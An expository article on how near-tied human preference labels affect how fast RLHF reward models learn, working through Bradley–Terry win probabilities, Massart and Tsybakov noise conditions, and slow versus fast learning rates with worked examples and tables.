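# Near-Ties in Human Preference Labels and How Fast Reward Models Can Learn

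## What are near-ties, and what is a fast learning rate?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model learns from human comparisons between pairs of responses, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to score each one consistently. These comparisons are expensive, so it matters how quickly a reward model improves as developers buy more of them. Statisticians have proved that this speed can depend on how often the two responses in a pair are so close that people split almost evenly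 between them.

### How a comparison becomes a label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons. For each prompt, two different language models wrote a response. Three to five annotators independently read both and picked one of six grades, from −3 (response 1 is much better) through −1 and +1 (one response is slightly better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no grade for a tie. The team kept the three grades closest to one another, discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. This rounding produced some ties. For example, two votes of +1 and one of −1 average to 1/3, which rounds to zero. The team left pairs with a zero out of reward-model training.

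Other teams let annotators declare a tie. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, and notes that developers commonly reduce such grades to a binary signal before training. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour. They could call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. In the simplest case, which most of the theory covers, a label records only which of two responses one annotator preferred.

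A label of this kind is partly luck. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. These percentages are rough because only ten people took part, but if the same person often changes their choice after three days, a single label cannot settle which response is better.

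The **win probability** of a pair, p, is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response to the second. The **preference margin** is δ = p − 1/2. A **near-tie** is a pair whose margin is small but not zero, for example one with p = 51%. At exactly 50%, the pair is an exact tie. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT responses that were shown side by side for a user to choose between. Their content is almost the same, so the pair may well be a near-tie from ordinary use. There is no agreed cut-off for "small", but the conditions further down don't need one because they cover every cut-off at once.

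### From reward gap to win probability

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It links the win probability to the **reward gap**, Δ, which is the true reward of the first response minus the true reward of the second:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

A reward gap of zero gives a win probability of 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Negative gaps mirror these, so −2 gives about 12%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in Elo points between two players in place of the reward gap. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change any win probability, because only the differences between rewards matter.

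Developers train the network by adjusting it until its reward gaps make the labels they collected as probable as possible. Reversing one label changes the logarithm of that probability by exactly |Δ|, the size of the gap the network assigns to the pair. For a gap of 0.04, the change is almost zero. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) concludes that disagreement on close pairs is expected noise, since the two outcomes are nearly equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model.

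Real comparisons need not follow the formula, so *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the win probabilities, which exist whether or not any set of rewards reproduces them. These are enough to define a near-tie, which depends only on p.

### What a wrong ordering costs

Suppose a test set contains five equally common kinds of pair. For each kind, the table shows the share of labels that a reward model predicts correctly when it ranks the two responses in the right order and when it reverses them.

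| Pair | Win probability p | Reward gap Δ | Accuracy, right order | Accuracy, wrong order | Cost of misordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 49% | 2 points |
| B | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| C | 25% | −1.10 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| D | 88% | 1.99 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| E | 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

Even the true reward mispredicts many of these labels, because annotators disagree with one another. Its **pairwise accuracy**, the share of held-out labels that its ordering predicts correctly, is the average of the fourth column, 73.8%. No model can do better on this test set, so 73.8% is the **accuracy ceiling**. In general the ceiling is 1/2 plus the average of |δ|, which here is 0.5 + 0.238. (The absolute value matters for pair C, where the second response is the better one.)

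Misordering a pair lowers the probability of being right about it from 1/2 + |δ| to 1/2 − |δ|, so expected accuracy on that pair falls by 2|δ|. This is 2 percentage points for pair A and 90 for pair E.

There are three ways to add up such mistakes, and they can give very different results. The **misordering rate** is the share of pairs that the model orders differently from the true reward, regardless of the labels. The **excess error** is the accuracy ceiling minus the model's pairwise accuracy. It equals the average over all pairs when each misordered pair counts as 2|δ| and every other pair counts as zero. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses this averaged form.

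A model that misorders only A and a model that misorders only E both have a misordering rate of 20%, but the first has an excess error of 0.4 points and the second has 18. A model that misorders both A and B has a misordering rate of 40%, but its excess error is 4.4 points, only about a quarter of the excess error from misordering E alone. Because these measures can differ so much, readers need to check what a paper means by "accuracy". Pukdee and colleagues use it for agreement with the true ordering, which is one minus the misordering rate. A perfect model scores 100% on that measure, while its pairwise accuracy on these five pairs would be 73.8%.

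**Regret** measures lost reward. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the true reward of the best available response minus the true reward of the response that the learned reward ranks highest, averaged over prompts. If the choice is between the two responses of a single pair, misordering them gives a regret of |Δ|, which is 0.04 for pair A and 2.94 for pair E. A mistake can reduce accuracy by at most 100 points, but |Δ| has no such limit, so regret penalizes the worst mistakes more heavily than accuracy does.

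With more than two responses, regret also depends only on which response the model ranks first. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 3, 1, 0.9 and 0.5. A model that puts the best one first and reverses the other three misorders three of the six pairs but has no regret. A model that puts the worst one first and keeps the others in order also misorders three pairs, but its regret is 2.5. Regret is probably the more important measure for someone who wants the chatbot to give good answers. Of the two measures, only excess error can be measured directly from annotators' labels, provided the ceiling is known.

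### Slow rates and fast rates

In statistics, a learning rate describes how the excess error shrinks as the number of labels n grows. At the **slow rate**, it shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many labels. A **fast rate** is any larger power of 1/n. The usual best case is 1/n, where halving the excess error takes twice as many labels.

The difference grows with each halving of the error. Suppose a reward model has an excess error of 4.4 points after 10,000 labels, and its developers want to halve it three times, to 0.55 points. They need 640,000 labels at the slow rate, but only 80,000 at the 1/n rate.

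A rate determines the shape of the error curve but not its height, so with few labels a model with a faster rate can still have the larger error. Only the excess error goes to zero, so even with unlimited labels, a model on either curve would still mispredict 26.2% of labels on the five pairs above. Audibert and Tsybakov constructed methods that learn faster than 1/n when the win probability varies smoothly enough from one pair to the next and near-ties are rare enough.

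Without any restriction on the win probabilities, no method can guarantee better than the slow rate. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) calls this worst-case view "over-pessimistic" and points out that the bad cases behind a related bound are those where probabilities may come arbitrarily close to 1/2. Massart and Nédélec, like others before them, restricted how close the probabilities come to 1/2, or how often they come close, because the order of a clear pair can be learned from few labels.

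### The Massart and Tsybakov conditions

The **Massart condition** forbids near-ties altogether. There must be a fixed number m > 0 such that every pair satisfies

|δ| ≥ m

Massart and Nédélec write the condition as |2p − 1| ≥ h, so their h is twice the m used here. The condition allows a lot of noise. If every pair had a win probability of 25% or 75%, a quarter of all labels would contradict the true ordering, but the guaranteed rate would still be of the same order as without noise, up to a logarithmic factor.

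The Massart condition does not allow pairs of responses that are almost equally good. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) illustrate this in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* with a logistic model, which uses the same S-shaped curve as Bradley and Terry's. In that model, the condition requires the quantity inside the curve (for preference data, the reward gap) to stay away from zero on essentially every example, which excludes many natural distributions. They mention ambiguous text as a realistic case that violates the condition.

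The **Tsybakov condition** tolerates near-ties as long as they are rare. For some constant C and some a > 0, and for every t > 0,

share of pairs with 0 < |δ| ≤ t is at most C · t^a

The number a is the **noise exponent**, and a larger a allows fewer near-ties. Halving the window around a 50–50 preference halves the permitted share of pairs inside it when a = 1, and cuts that share to a quarter when a = 2. When a = 0, the condition excludes nothing. The Massart condition corresponds to an infinite a.

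Audibert and Tsybakov write α for the exponent called a here, while Hanneke and colleagues use an α for which a = α/(1 − α). Audibert and Tsybakov also leave exact ties out of the count, which is reasonable because misordering an exact tie does not increase the expected error. Hanneke and colleagues count them, so any fixed positive share of exact ties violates their version of the condition.

Three hypothetical populations of pairs show how the conditions differ. In the first, every win probability is at most 30% or at least 70%. In the second, all win probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common. In the third, win probabilities are concentrated near 50%. The share of pairs with |δ| ≤ t is 1/log₂(1/t), which falls more slowly than any positive power of t as t approaches 0.

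| Population | Pairs between 40% and 60% | Pairs between 49% and 51% | Pairs between 49.9% and 50.1% | Massart | Tsybakov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 0% | 0% | 0% | yes, m = 0.2 | yes, for any a |
| Even spread | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | no | yes, a = 1 |
| Pile-up at the coin flip | 30% | 15% | 10% | no | no |

For model classes of limited complexity, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best guaranteed rate is n^(-2/3) when the exponent a is 1, and that it approaches 1/n as a grows. With the even spread (a = 1), the developers who wanted three halvings would need about 226,000 labels, compared with 640,000 at the slow rate and 80,000 at the fastest.

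The Massart condition is easy to satisfy in a way that means little. Any finite list of pairs without exact ties satisfies it, with m equal to the smallest margin on the list. For the five pairs A to E, m = 0.01. But in Massart and Nédélec's bounds, a margin this small makes no difference until the number of labels exceeds about 2,500 times the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. For a large neural network, that could be an enormous number of labels. The size of the smallest margin matters as much as its existence, and so does the share of pairs near it.

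Either condition is hard to check on real data. The even spread and the pile-up put similar shares of pairs in the table's widest window, 20% and 30%. They differ clearly only in the narrow windows, but five annotators per pair measure a win probability only to within about 20 percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell which pairs fall inside those windows. The evidence on human labels is therefore indirect and comes from agreement between annotators, ratings of preference strength and counts of declared ties. The question is whether real preference labels are clear often enough for the fast prediction to apply.

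## Why do labels far from a coin flip speed up learning?

The classical theory of learning rates deals with binary classification, where a rule predicts which of two classes an object belongs to. Preference prediction has the same form. The object is a pair of responses, and the class is the response the annotator preferred. A rule ranks the responses in each pair. The best rule ranks the first response higher when its win probability is above 50%, and this rule's pairwise accuracy is the accuracy ceiling.

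The easiest learning method to analyse searches a fixed class of rules and keeps the one that mispredicts the fewest of the n training labels. Developers instead train reward models by making the labels as probable as possible, which needs a separate analysis. The number of labels the mistake-counting method needs depends on the VC dimension of the class, V, which is the largest number of pairs that its rules can order in every possible combination. If V = 3, the class contains all eight combinations of orderings for some set of three pairs, but does not contain all sixteen for any set of four.

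Most of the bounds below assume that pairs are drawn independently and that the class of rules contains the best rule. If it doesn't, Massart and Nédélec's upper bounds grow by twice the smallest excess error of any rule in the class, and more labels can't reduce this added term.

### The near-ties behind the slow rate

With no condition on the win probabilities, the mistake-counting method's expected excess error is at most a constant times √(V/n), and no other method can guarantee a smaller order of magnitude. Massart and Nédélec prove this lower limit by constructing populations of pairs on which every method does badly.

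The construction starts from V pairs that the class can order in every combination. Of these, V − 1 are near-ties, each with a win probability of either (1 + h)/2 or (1 − h)/2, and the labels of one pair give no information about another. The remaining pair always has the same winner and only fills up the rest of the data. Here h equals 2|δ|, so it is also the accuracy lost by misordering a near-tie. For example, a win probability of 55% gives h = 0.1, a loss of 10 percentage points.

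It takes about 1/h² labels of the same pair to tell these two win probabilities apart. Massart and Nédélec choose the frequencies so that each near-tie receives only 2/9 of that number on average. With 100 near-ties and 10,000 labels, their construction sets h to √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so the win probabilities are 45% or 55%. Each near-tie gets about 22 labels. A majority vote among 22 such labels picks the wrong response in about a third of cases. The near-ties make up 22% of the data, so the excess error is about 0.7 percentage points. (The proof covers every method, not only majority votes, and guarantees an excess error of at least 0.19 points here.)

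With 40,000 labels, a learner would order these pairs more reliably. But a guarantee has to hold for every population, and one with win probabilities of 47.5% and 52.5% is as hard to learn from 40,000 labels as this one was from 10,000. Each near-tie gets about 89 labels, the majority is still wrong in about a third of cases, and the excess error is about 0.36 points. Quadrupling the labels has halved the excess error, which is the slow rate.

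The slow rate therefore comes from a sequence of populations whose near-ties move closer to 50% as n grows. Developers who buy more labels from one fixed population face the slow rate only if that population has near-ties arbitrarily close to 50%, as it does when preferences cluster around 50%.

### When the fast regime begins

Now suppose that the Massart condition holds, so that misordering any pair costs at least h. The near-ties in the construction can't move any closer to 50%, but they can become rarer. A pair stays hard to order while it receives fewer than about 1/h² labels, which means that its share of the data is below about 1/(nh²). If V pairs are this rare and a learner misorders a fixed fraction of them, the excess error is, up to a constant,

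V × 1/(nh²) × h = V/(nh)

This shrinks like 1/n. The V shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the calculation holds only when n is at least V/h². With fewer labels, the condition makes no difference and the worst case is still √(V/n). Massart and Nédélec proved that the worst-case excess error is of the order of the smaller of √(V/n) and V/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor. Both expressions equal h when n = V/h².

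| Win probability of the closest pairs | h | Crossover, V/h² | Crossover if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% or 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 V | 2,500,000 labels |
| 55% or 45% | 0.1 | 100 V | 100,000 labels |
| 60% or 40% | 0.2 | 25 V | 25,000 labels |
| 75% or 25% | 0.5 | 4 V | 4,000 labels |
| 95% or 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 V | 1,200 labels |

These numbers leave out constants, so only their orders of magnitude are informative. Halving the smallest margin quadruples the number of labels needed to reach the fast regime. With V = 1,000, a dataset of 40,000 comparisons would be past the crossover if no win probability lay between 40% and 60%, but not if the closest pairs had a 55% win probability. A VC dimension of 1,000 is very small for a neural network.

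The logarithmic factor can be large too. Massart and Nédélec's upper bound multiplies V/(nh) by 1 + ln(nh²/V), which is 5.6 when n is a hundred times its crossover value. V/(nh) is then ten times smaller than √(V/n), but the guarantee with the logarithm is only about 1.8 times smaller. The factor disappears for some classes, but Massart and Nédélec showed that it is unavoidable for linear rules with two or more inputs.

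The average amount of label noise matters much less than where the noise occurs. Massart and Nédélec compare their result with an earlier bound by Devroye and Lugosi, which is of order √(LV/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where L is the share of labels that even the best rule mispredicts. When every win probability is 25% or 75%, L is 25%, so the earlier bound only halves √(V/n), while the bound based on margins is of order V/n.

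### How small errors reduce the role of luck

The 1/n rate also follows from a more general argument that still works when near-ties are rare instead of absent. Suppose a rule has excess error E. The mistake-counting method picks this rule over the best one only if chance in the training labels makes up for that disadvantage.

We can estimate how much chance affects the comparison by scoring each label +1 if only the inferior rule mispredicts it, −1 if only the best rule does, and 0 otherwise. The scores average E in the long run. The score is zero wherever the two rules agree, however noisy the label, so its variance is at most the share of pairs on which they disagree. Assuming for now that there are no exact ties, that share is the inferior rule's misordering rate, M. Over n labels, chance typically moves the average score by about √(M/n) or less.

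Under the Massart condition every misordered pair costs at least h, so E ≥ hM, and M is at most E/h. The inferior rule has a realistic chance of winning only if luck is about as large as its disadvantage:

E ≤ √(E/(nh)), and therefore E ≤ 1/(nh)

This bound is for one rival rule. A flexible class contains many, and the possibility that at least one of them fits the sample better than the best rule by chance raises the bound to about V/(nh), again up to a logarithm. As E falls, the remaining rivals agree with the best rule on more pairs, so they can gain less by chance on the sample. Without a noise condition, their agreement need not increase. If all pairs are near-ties, a rule can misorder every pair while adding almost no error, so M can stay close to 1, and the same calculation gives only the weaker bound √(V/n).

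As an example, the table uses a rule with an excess error of 0.5 percentage points and 10,000 training labels. It compares three populations: the one with only clear pairs (no win probability between 30% and 70%), the one with win probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and one with no restriction.

| Population | Largest possible misordering rate | Typical luck |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 1.25% | 0.11 points |
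| Even spread | 10% | 0.32 points |
| No restriction | 100% | 1 point |

With clear pairs only, this rule's disadvantage of 0.5 points is more than four times the typical effect of luck, so the method will almost always reject it in favour of the best rule. Without any restriction on the pairs, the effect of luck can be twice as large as the disadvantage.

### Rare near-ties

The 10% figure for the even spread assumes that the pairs closest to a coin flip are misordered first, because those errors lose the fewest points. In that population, 10% of pairs have win probabilities between 45% and 55%. Misordering one of them loses an average of 5 points on that pair, so misordering all of them loses 0.5 points across the population.

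Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal aggregation of classifiers in statistical learning*, derived the general version of this relation. Take a rule that misorders a share M of the pairs, and choose any cut-off t. Under the Tsybakov condition, at most C·t^a of the pairs have a margin of t or less. The rule must therefore also misorder at least M − C·t^a clearer pairs, each of which costs more than 2t:

E ≥ 2t · (M − C·t^a)

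This holds for every cut-off, so Tsybakov picks the one that makes the right-hand side largest, where C·t^a = M/(a+1). The result is

M ≤ constant × E^(a/(1+a))

When a = 1, M is at most of order √E. As a grows, the exponent approaches 1, and the relation becomes the one for the Massart condition. Using this bound on M in the luck calculation, E ≤ √(VM/n), gives

E ≤ constant × (V/n)^((1+a)/(2+a))

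Massart and Nédélec proved this rate for classes with a finite VC dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

| Noise exponent a | Excess error shrinks like | Labels needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 1/2 | n^(−3/5) | 3.2 times |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | 2.5 times |
| infinite (Massart) | n^(−1) | 2 times |

Tsybakov showed that the mistake-counting method reaches the rate that the population allows without being adjusted for a, so developers would benefit from near-ties being rare even if they had never measured how rare they are.

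A very flexible class of rules can cancel the benefit, however. Tsybakov studied classes too rich to have a finite VC dimension and measured their complexity by a number ρ. The logarithm of the number of rules needed to approximate every rule in such a class, to within a share ε of the pairs, grows like ε^(−ρ). For ρ below 1, the rate is n^(−(1+a)/(2+a+aρ)), and Tsybakov proved that no method can improve on it for classes with smooth boundaries. With ρ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.57 for a = 1 and only 0.67 under the Massart condition. As ρ approaches 1, the exponent falls to 1/2 for every a. Having few near-ties therefore gives a fast rate only if the best ordering is also simple enough to learn.

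### Exact ties

Exact ties add nothing to excess error, since 2|δ| is zero for them. They do complicate the variance argument, because a rule could disagree with the best one on all of them. Audibert and Tsybakov solve this by noting that there are many best rules, which differ only on exact ties. They compare each learned rule with the best rule that makes the same choices on those ties. The two then disagree only where a mistake adds to excess error, so the relation between M and E doesn't depend on the number of exact ties.

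Labels on exact ties can still cause mistakes on other pairs. Suppose the class contains only two rules, and half of all pairs are exact ties, which the two rules order in opposite ways. The rules also disagree on a small group of clear pairs, which make up 0.5% of the data and have a win probability of 95%. Among 10,000 labels, about 50 are on the clear pairs, and the better rule typically matches about 45 more of these than the worse rule does. But the 5,000 or so labels on exact ties are coin flips, and by chance one rule typically matches about 70 more of them than the other. The worse rule therefore matches more labels overall about a quarter of the time. Tsybakov's 2004 condition rules this case out because it counts exact ties, as does the condition of Hanneke and colleagues.

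### Estimating the win probability first

The mistake-counting method never estimates how clear a pair is. A plug-in rule estimates each pair's win probability, then ranks the first response higher if the estimate is above 50%. A Bradley–Terry reward model works similarly, since its reward gap implies a win probability and the sign of the gap gives the ordering.

Audibert and Tsybakov analysed plug-in rules that estimate a pair's win probability from the labels of similar pairs. They describe each pair by d numerical inputs and assume the win probability varies smoothly with them. The smoothness, β, is roughly the number of derivatives the win probability has. They also assume pairs are neither extremely rare nor extremely concentrated anywhere in the region where they occur. The typical error of the estimated win probability, ε, then shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)).

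A plug-in rule misorders a pair only if its estimate is off by at least |δ|. Most mistakes therefore concern pairs with a margin of about ε or less. At most a share C·ε^a of the pairs has such a small margin, and each mistake costs at most 2ε, so together they cost at most about ε^(1+a). Clearer pairs contribute little, because the probability of a large estimation error falls off exponentially. Exact ties contribute nothing. The excess error is at most of order

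n^(−β(1+a)/(2β+d))

Audibert and Tsybakov also proved that if aβ ≤ d, no method can guarantee a faster rate under these assumptions.

The rate slows sharply as the number of inputs, d, grows. With β = 2 and d = 2, the rate is n^(−1/3) without a noise condition and n^(−2/3) with a = 1. With ten inputs, these become n^(−1/7) and n^(−2/7). Halving the excess error then takes 128 times as many labels without the condition and about 11 times as many with it. Even n^(−2/7) is slower than the slow rate of n^(−1/2), which the plug-in rate beats only if aβ is greater than d/2.

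The rate also gets worse if some kinds of pair can be extremely rare. Audibert and Tsybakov showed that the best possible rate in that case is n^(−β(1+a)/((2+a)β+d)), which is never faster than 1/n. With β = 2, d = 2 and a = 1, it is n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3). Preference data probably contain many rare kinds of pair, because prompts cover so many subjects, so this slower rate seems to me the more relevant one for a cautious estimate.

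Under the stronger assumption, the exponent exceeds 1 when (a − 1)β is greater than d. Audibert and Tsybakov give an example in which the inputs are spread evenly over a ball and the win probability is 1/2 − C·r², where r is the distance from the centre. In six dimensions, a = 3, and the win probability is smooth enough for any β. For β = 6 the rate is n^(−4/3). But in this population the first response never has a win probability above 50%, so always choosing the second response is optimal.

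Audibert and Tsybakov state that if a and aβ are both greater than 1, the win probability can't cross 50% anywhere inside the region where pairs occur. A smooth function can't jump, and if the win probability passes from 49% to 51% at a limited speed, the share of pairs within t of 50% is at least proportional to t, so a is at most 1. a can exceed 1 only if the win probability touches 50% and turns back, or if an empty band separates the pairs above 50% from those below.

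This restriction is serious for preference data because swapping the two responses in a pair changes a win probability of 80% to 20%. If a series of small steps can turn a pair into its swapped version without leaving the region where pairs occur, the win probability must pass through 50% along the way. Then, if β is at least 1, a is at most 1, and the plug-in rate is at best n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is always slower than 1/n. How close a comes to 1 depends on the distribution of reward gaps.

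Under Audibert and Tsybakov's assumptions, the excess error of a plug-in rule shrinks exponentially in n when no win probabilities fall in a band around one half (the Massart condition). This is consistent with Massart and Nédélec's lower bound of order V/(nh), because that bound relies on rare pairs whose labels give no information about one another. Audibert and Tsybakov exclude such pairs by assuming that every pair has many neighbours with similar win probabilities.

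### Labelling items instead of pairs

In the results so far, each label belongs to its own independently drawn pair. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, by Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, instead studies data in which each label belongs to a single item, such as a document marked as relevant or irrelevant to a search. The learner forms all possible pairs from the n labelled items and looks for the rule that misorders the fewest. A thousand items give 499,500 pairs, but these overlap, so they are not independent. Statisticians call an average over all such pairs a U-statistic.

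Let q(x) be the probability that item x gets the better label. Misordering two items x and x′ costs |q(x) − q(x′)|. The noise condition of Clémençon and colleagues requires that, for some exponent b between 0 and 1 and some constant c, every item x satisfies

average over x′ of |q(x) − q(x′)|^(−b) ≤ c

This condition allows near-ties but limits how many any one item can have. Under it, the excess error shrinks like (V log n / n)^(1/(2−b)). If no narrow range of q contains too many items, the condition holds for every b below 1, and the rate comes arbitrarily close to 1/n.

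Independent pairs from the same population would give a much weaker guarantee. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of pairs with |q(x) − q(x′)| below t is about 2t, so a = 1 and the variance argument gives a rate of n^(−2/3). Clémençon and colleagues point out that their reasoning would give the fastest rate from independent pairs only if |q(x) − q(x′)| stayed above a fixed number for all distinct items, which requires q to take discrete values.

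Forming all pairs helps because it averages out luck. Suppose a rule misorders each item relative to 5% of the others. With independent pairs, the variance in the luck calculation is at most 5%. With all pairs, each item's label enters n − 1 comparisons, and the square of that 5%, 0.25%, takes its place, up to a constant factor and a smaller remainder.

Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2016) showed in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* that, with n items, a random sample of about n pairs is enough to keep the n^(−1/2) rate. For 10,000 items, that means about 10,000 comparisons instead of about 50 million.

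Human preference data rarely have this structure. Annotators label pairs, and they compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt. In HelpSteer3-Preference, each prompt has two responses, so each response is compared with only one other and chance variation can't average out over several partners. The near-1/n rate for ranking therefore doesn't carry over to such data, even if the true rewards are well spread out. For a class with finite VC dimension and an even spread of win probabilities, the guarantee remains n^(−2/3).

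## When do Bradley–Terry rewards produce few near-ties?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair's win probability depends only on its reward gap, so the distribution of reward gaps determines the noise exponent a. That distribution depends on what people like and on which responses developers choose to compare.

### From reward gaps to the noise exponent

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap shows that a pair has a preference margin of at most t exactly when

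|Δ| ≤ log((1/2 + t) / (1/2 − t))

For small t, the right-hand side is about 4t. Win probabilities between 49% and 51% correspond to gaps of up to 0.04 in either direction, and those between 40% and 60% to gaps of up to 0.41. (Luo and colleagues use the same factor of four to restate their margin assumption in terms of rewards.)

The share of pairs in a narrow window around 50% is therefore the share with a gap between −4t and 4t. Let f be the density of the reward gaps, so that f(0) measures how common gaps close to zero are. If the density is continuous, finite and positive at zero, the share is about

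8 · f(0) · t

Halving the window halves the share, so a = 1. For example, when win probabilities are spread evenly, f(0) is 1/4 and the share is 2t.

An exponent other than 1 requires the density of gaps to fall to zero or grow without limit as the gap Δ approaches zero. If the density behaves like |Δ|^(a−1) for small gaps, the share of pairs in the window is proportional to t^a. For a = 2, the density falls to zero in a V shape, so gaps of 0.1 are half as common as gaps of 0.2. For a = 1/2, it grows like 1/√|Δ|. A density that dips at Δ = 0 but stays positive, or has a tall but finite peak there, still gives a = 1.

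### The scale of the rewards

If the gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their density at zero is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, so the exponent is 1 for any standard deviation. The table compares three normal distributions with a V-shaped one, whose density is 2|Δ|·exp(−2Δ²) and whose exponent is 2. The last two columns show the excess error of a learned reward whose gaps have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.02.

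| Distribution of gaps | a | Pairs between 40% and 60% | Pairs between 49% and 51% | Excess error, gaps off by 0.2 | Excess error, gaps off by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 31% | 3.2% | 0.39 points | 0.0040 points |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 1 | 16% | 1.6% | 0.20 points | 0.0020 points |
| Normal, standard deviation 4 | 1 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.10 points | 0.0010 points |
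| V-shaped | 2 | 28% | 0.3% | 0.36 points | 0.0004 points |

Multiplying every reward by four turns a 60% preference into an 84% preference and moves most pairs away from 50%. It also divides the share of pairs in any narrow window around 50% by four. That share still shrinks in proportion to the window's width, so only the constant C in the Tsybakov condition improves. In the variance argument for the mistake-counting method, the number of labels needed to reach a given excess error is proportional to √C when a = 1. Multiplying the rewards by four therefore halves the number of labels needed, but halving the error still takes 2.8 times as many labels.

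With a realistic number of labels, the constant can matter more than the exponent. The V-shaped distribution has the better exponent, but when the learned gaps are off by 0.2, its excess error is more than three times that of the widest normal distribution. The two excess errors become equal only when the gaps are off by about 0.05. Even if the squared error of the gaps falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, which is the usual best case, reducing the error from 0.2 to 0.05 takes 16 times as many labels.

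Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of small gaps in a simulation with 16 items. They trained a small neural network on comparisons generated from one reward function, and then on comparisons from a second that ranked the items identically but spaced their rewards evenly. With even spacing, the smallest gap was 0.125, so every win probability was at least about 3 percentage points from 50%. When the network had few comparisons, it recovered the ordering clearly better from the evenly spaced rewards, with most of the improvement on pairs that were closest under the first function. The advantage shrank with more comparisons.

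### Can near-ties be absent altogether?

The Massart condition requires the rewards of any two distinct responses to differ by at least some fixed positive amount. This is impossible if the reward varies continuously and small steps can turn a pair of responses into its swapped version. Whether such steps exist depends on the space of responses. If responses were points on a plane, two of them could trade places without meeting, and the difference between their rewards would pass through every small value before changing sign.

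If responses are points on a line, a continuous reward can rank them so that no two different responses tie. Near-ties still occur, because the reward gap shrinks to zero as two responses approach each other. Samuel Eilenberg worked out the general rule in 1941. As *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) states it, a connected space with at least two points has a continuous ranking without ties if and only if the set of pairs of different points is disconnected. On a line, that set has two separate parts, one where the first point is to the left of the second and one where it is to the right, because two points can't trade places without meeting. On a plane, the set is connected, so some different responses must tie.

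This proves that near-ties exist among the possible pairs, but not that developers collect them. If pairs can come from every region of a connected space, near-ties make up a positive share of the data and the Massart condition fails for every m. That share could still be small, depending on how steeply the reward changes near ties and how often developers sample pairs there.

Text doesn't vary continuously, and inserting the word "not" can change the reward abruptly. *Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* (2020) extends Eilenberg's theorem to spaces made of separate pieces and shows that only pieces with more than one point can prevent a ranking without ties. All texts can therefore be ranked without a tie if each counts as an isolated point.

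But this smallest gap is far too small to be useful for most rewards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), there are about 10^94 different 20-token texts. If their rewards all lie within a range of 10, at least two must be within about 10^(−93) of each other. The smallest gap is useful only if the reward has a few distinct levels, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Every pair is then either an exact tie or clearly separated.

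A more practical way to avoid near-ties is to never compare responses of similar quality. This creates the empty band around 50% that Audibert and Tsybakov describe. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and approximated each prompt's scores by a normal distribution. One of their recipes paired a response about two standard deviations above the prompt's average with one about two below. If the reward model is accurate and the standard deviation of the scores stays above some minimum across all prompts, these pairs include no near-ties.

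### Where the two responses come from

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the rejected response in a pair can come from the model that wrote the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a generator built to produce bad answers, or people. It warns that labels are noisy and expensive when the two responses are too similar, and that the data teach only coarse distinctions when they are too different.

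**Two responses from one model.** Independent sampling from a single model always produces near-ties or exact ties, even though text is discrete. For example, if a model's responses to a prompt all have rewards within a range of 10, that range can be divided into 25 intervals of width 0.4. However the rewards are distributed, two independent responses fall in the same interval at least 1/25 of the time, so at least 4% of pairs have win probabilities between 40% and 60%. The same calculation with narrower intervals shows that this share shrinks no faster than in proportion to the width of the window around 50%, so a is at most 1 unless the pairs inside the window are exact ties.

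If the rewards have a density, the density of the gaps between them is highest at zero. This is true even when the responses form a good and a bad cluster, because at least half of the pairs then come from within a single cluster. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports such clusters in the scores that reward models gave to many responses to the same maths problem. It suggests that Bradley–Terry training may pull the scores apart, so the true rewards need not be clustered.

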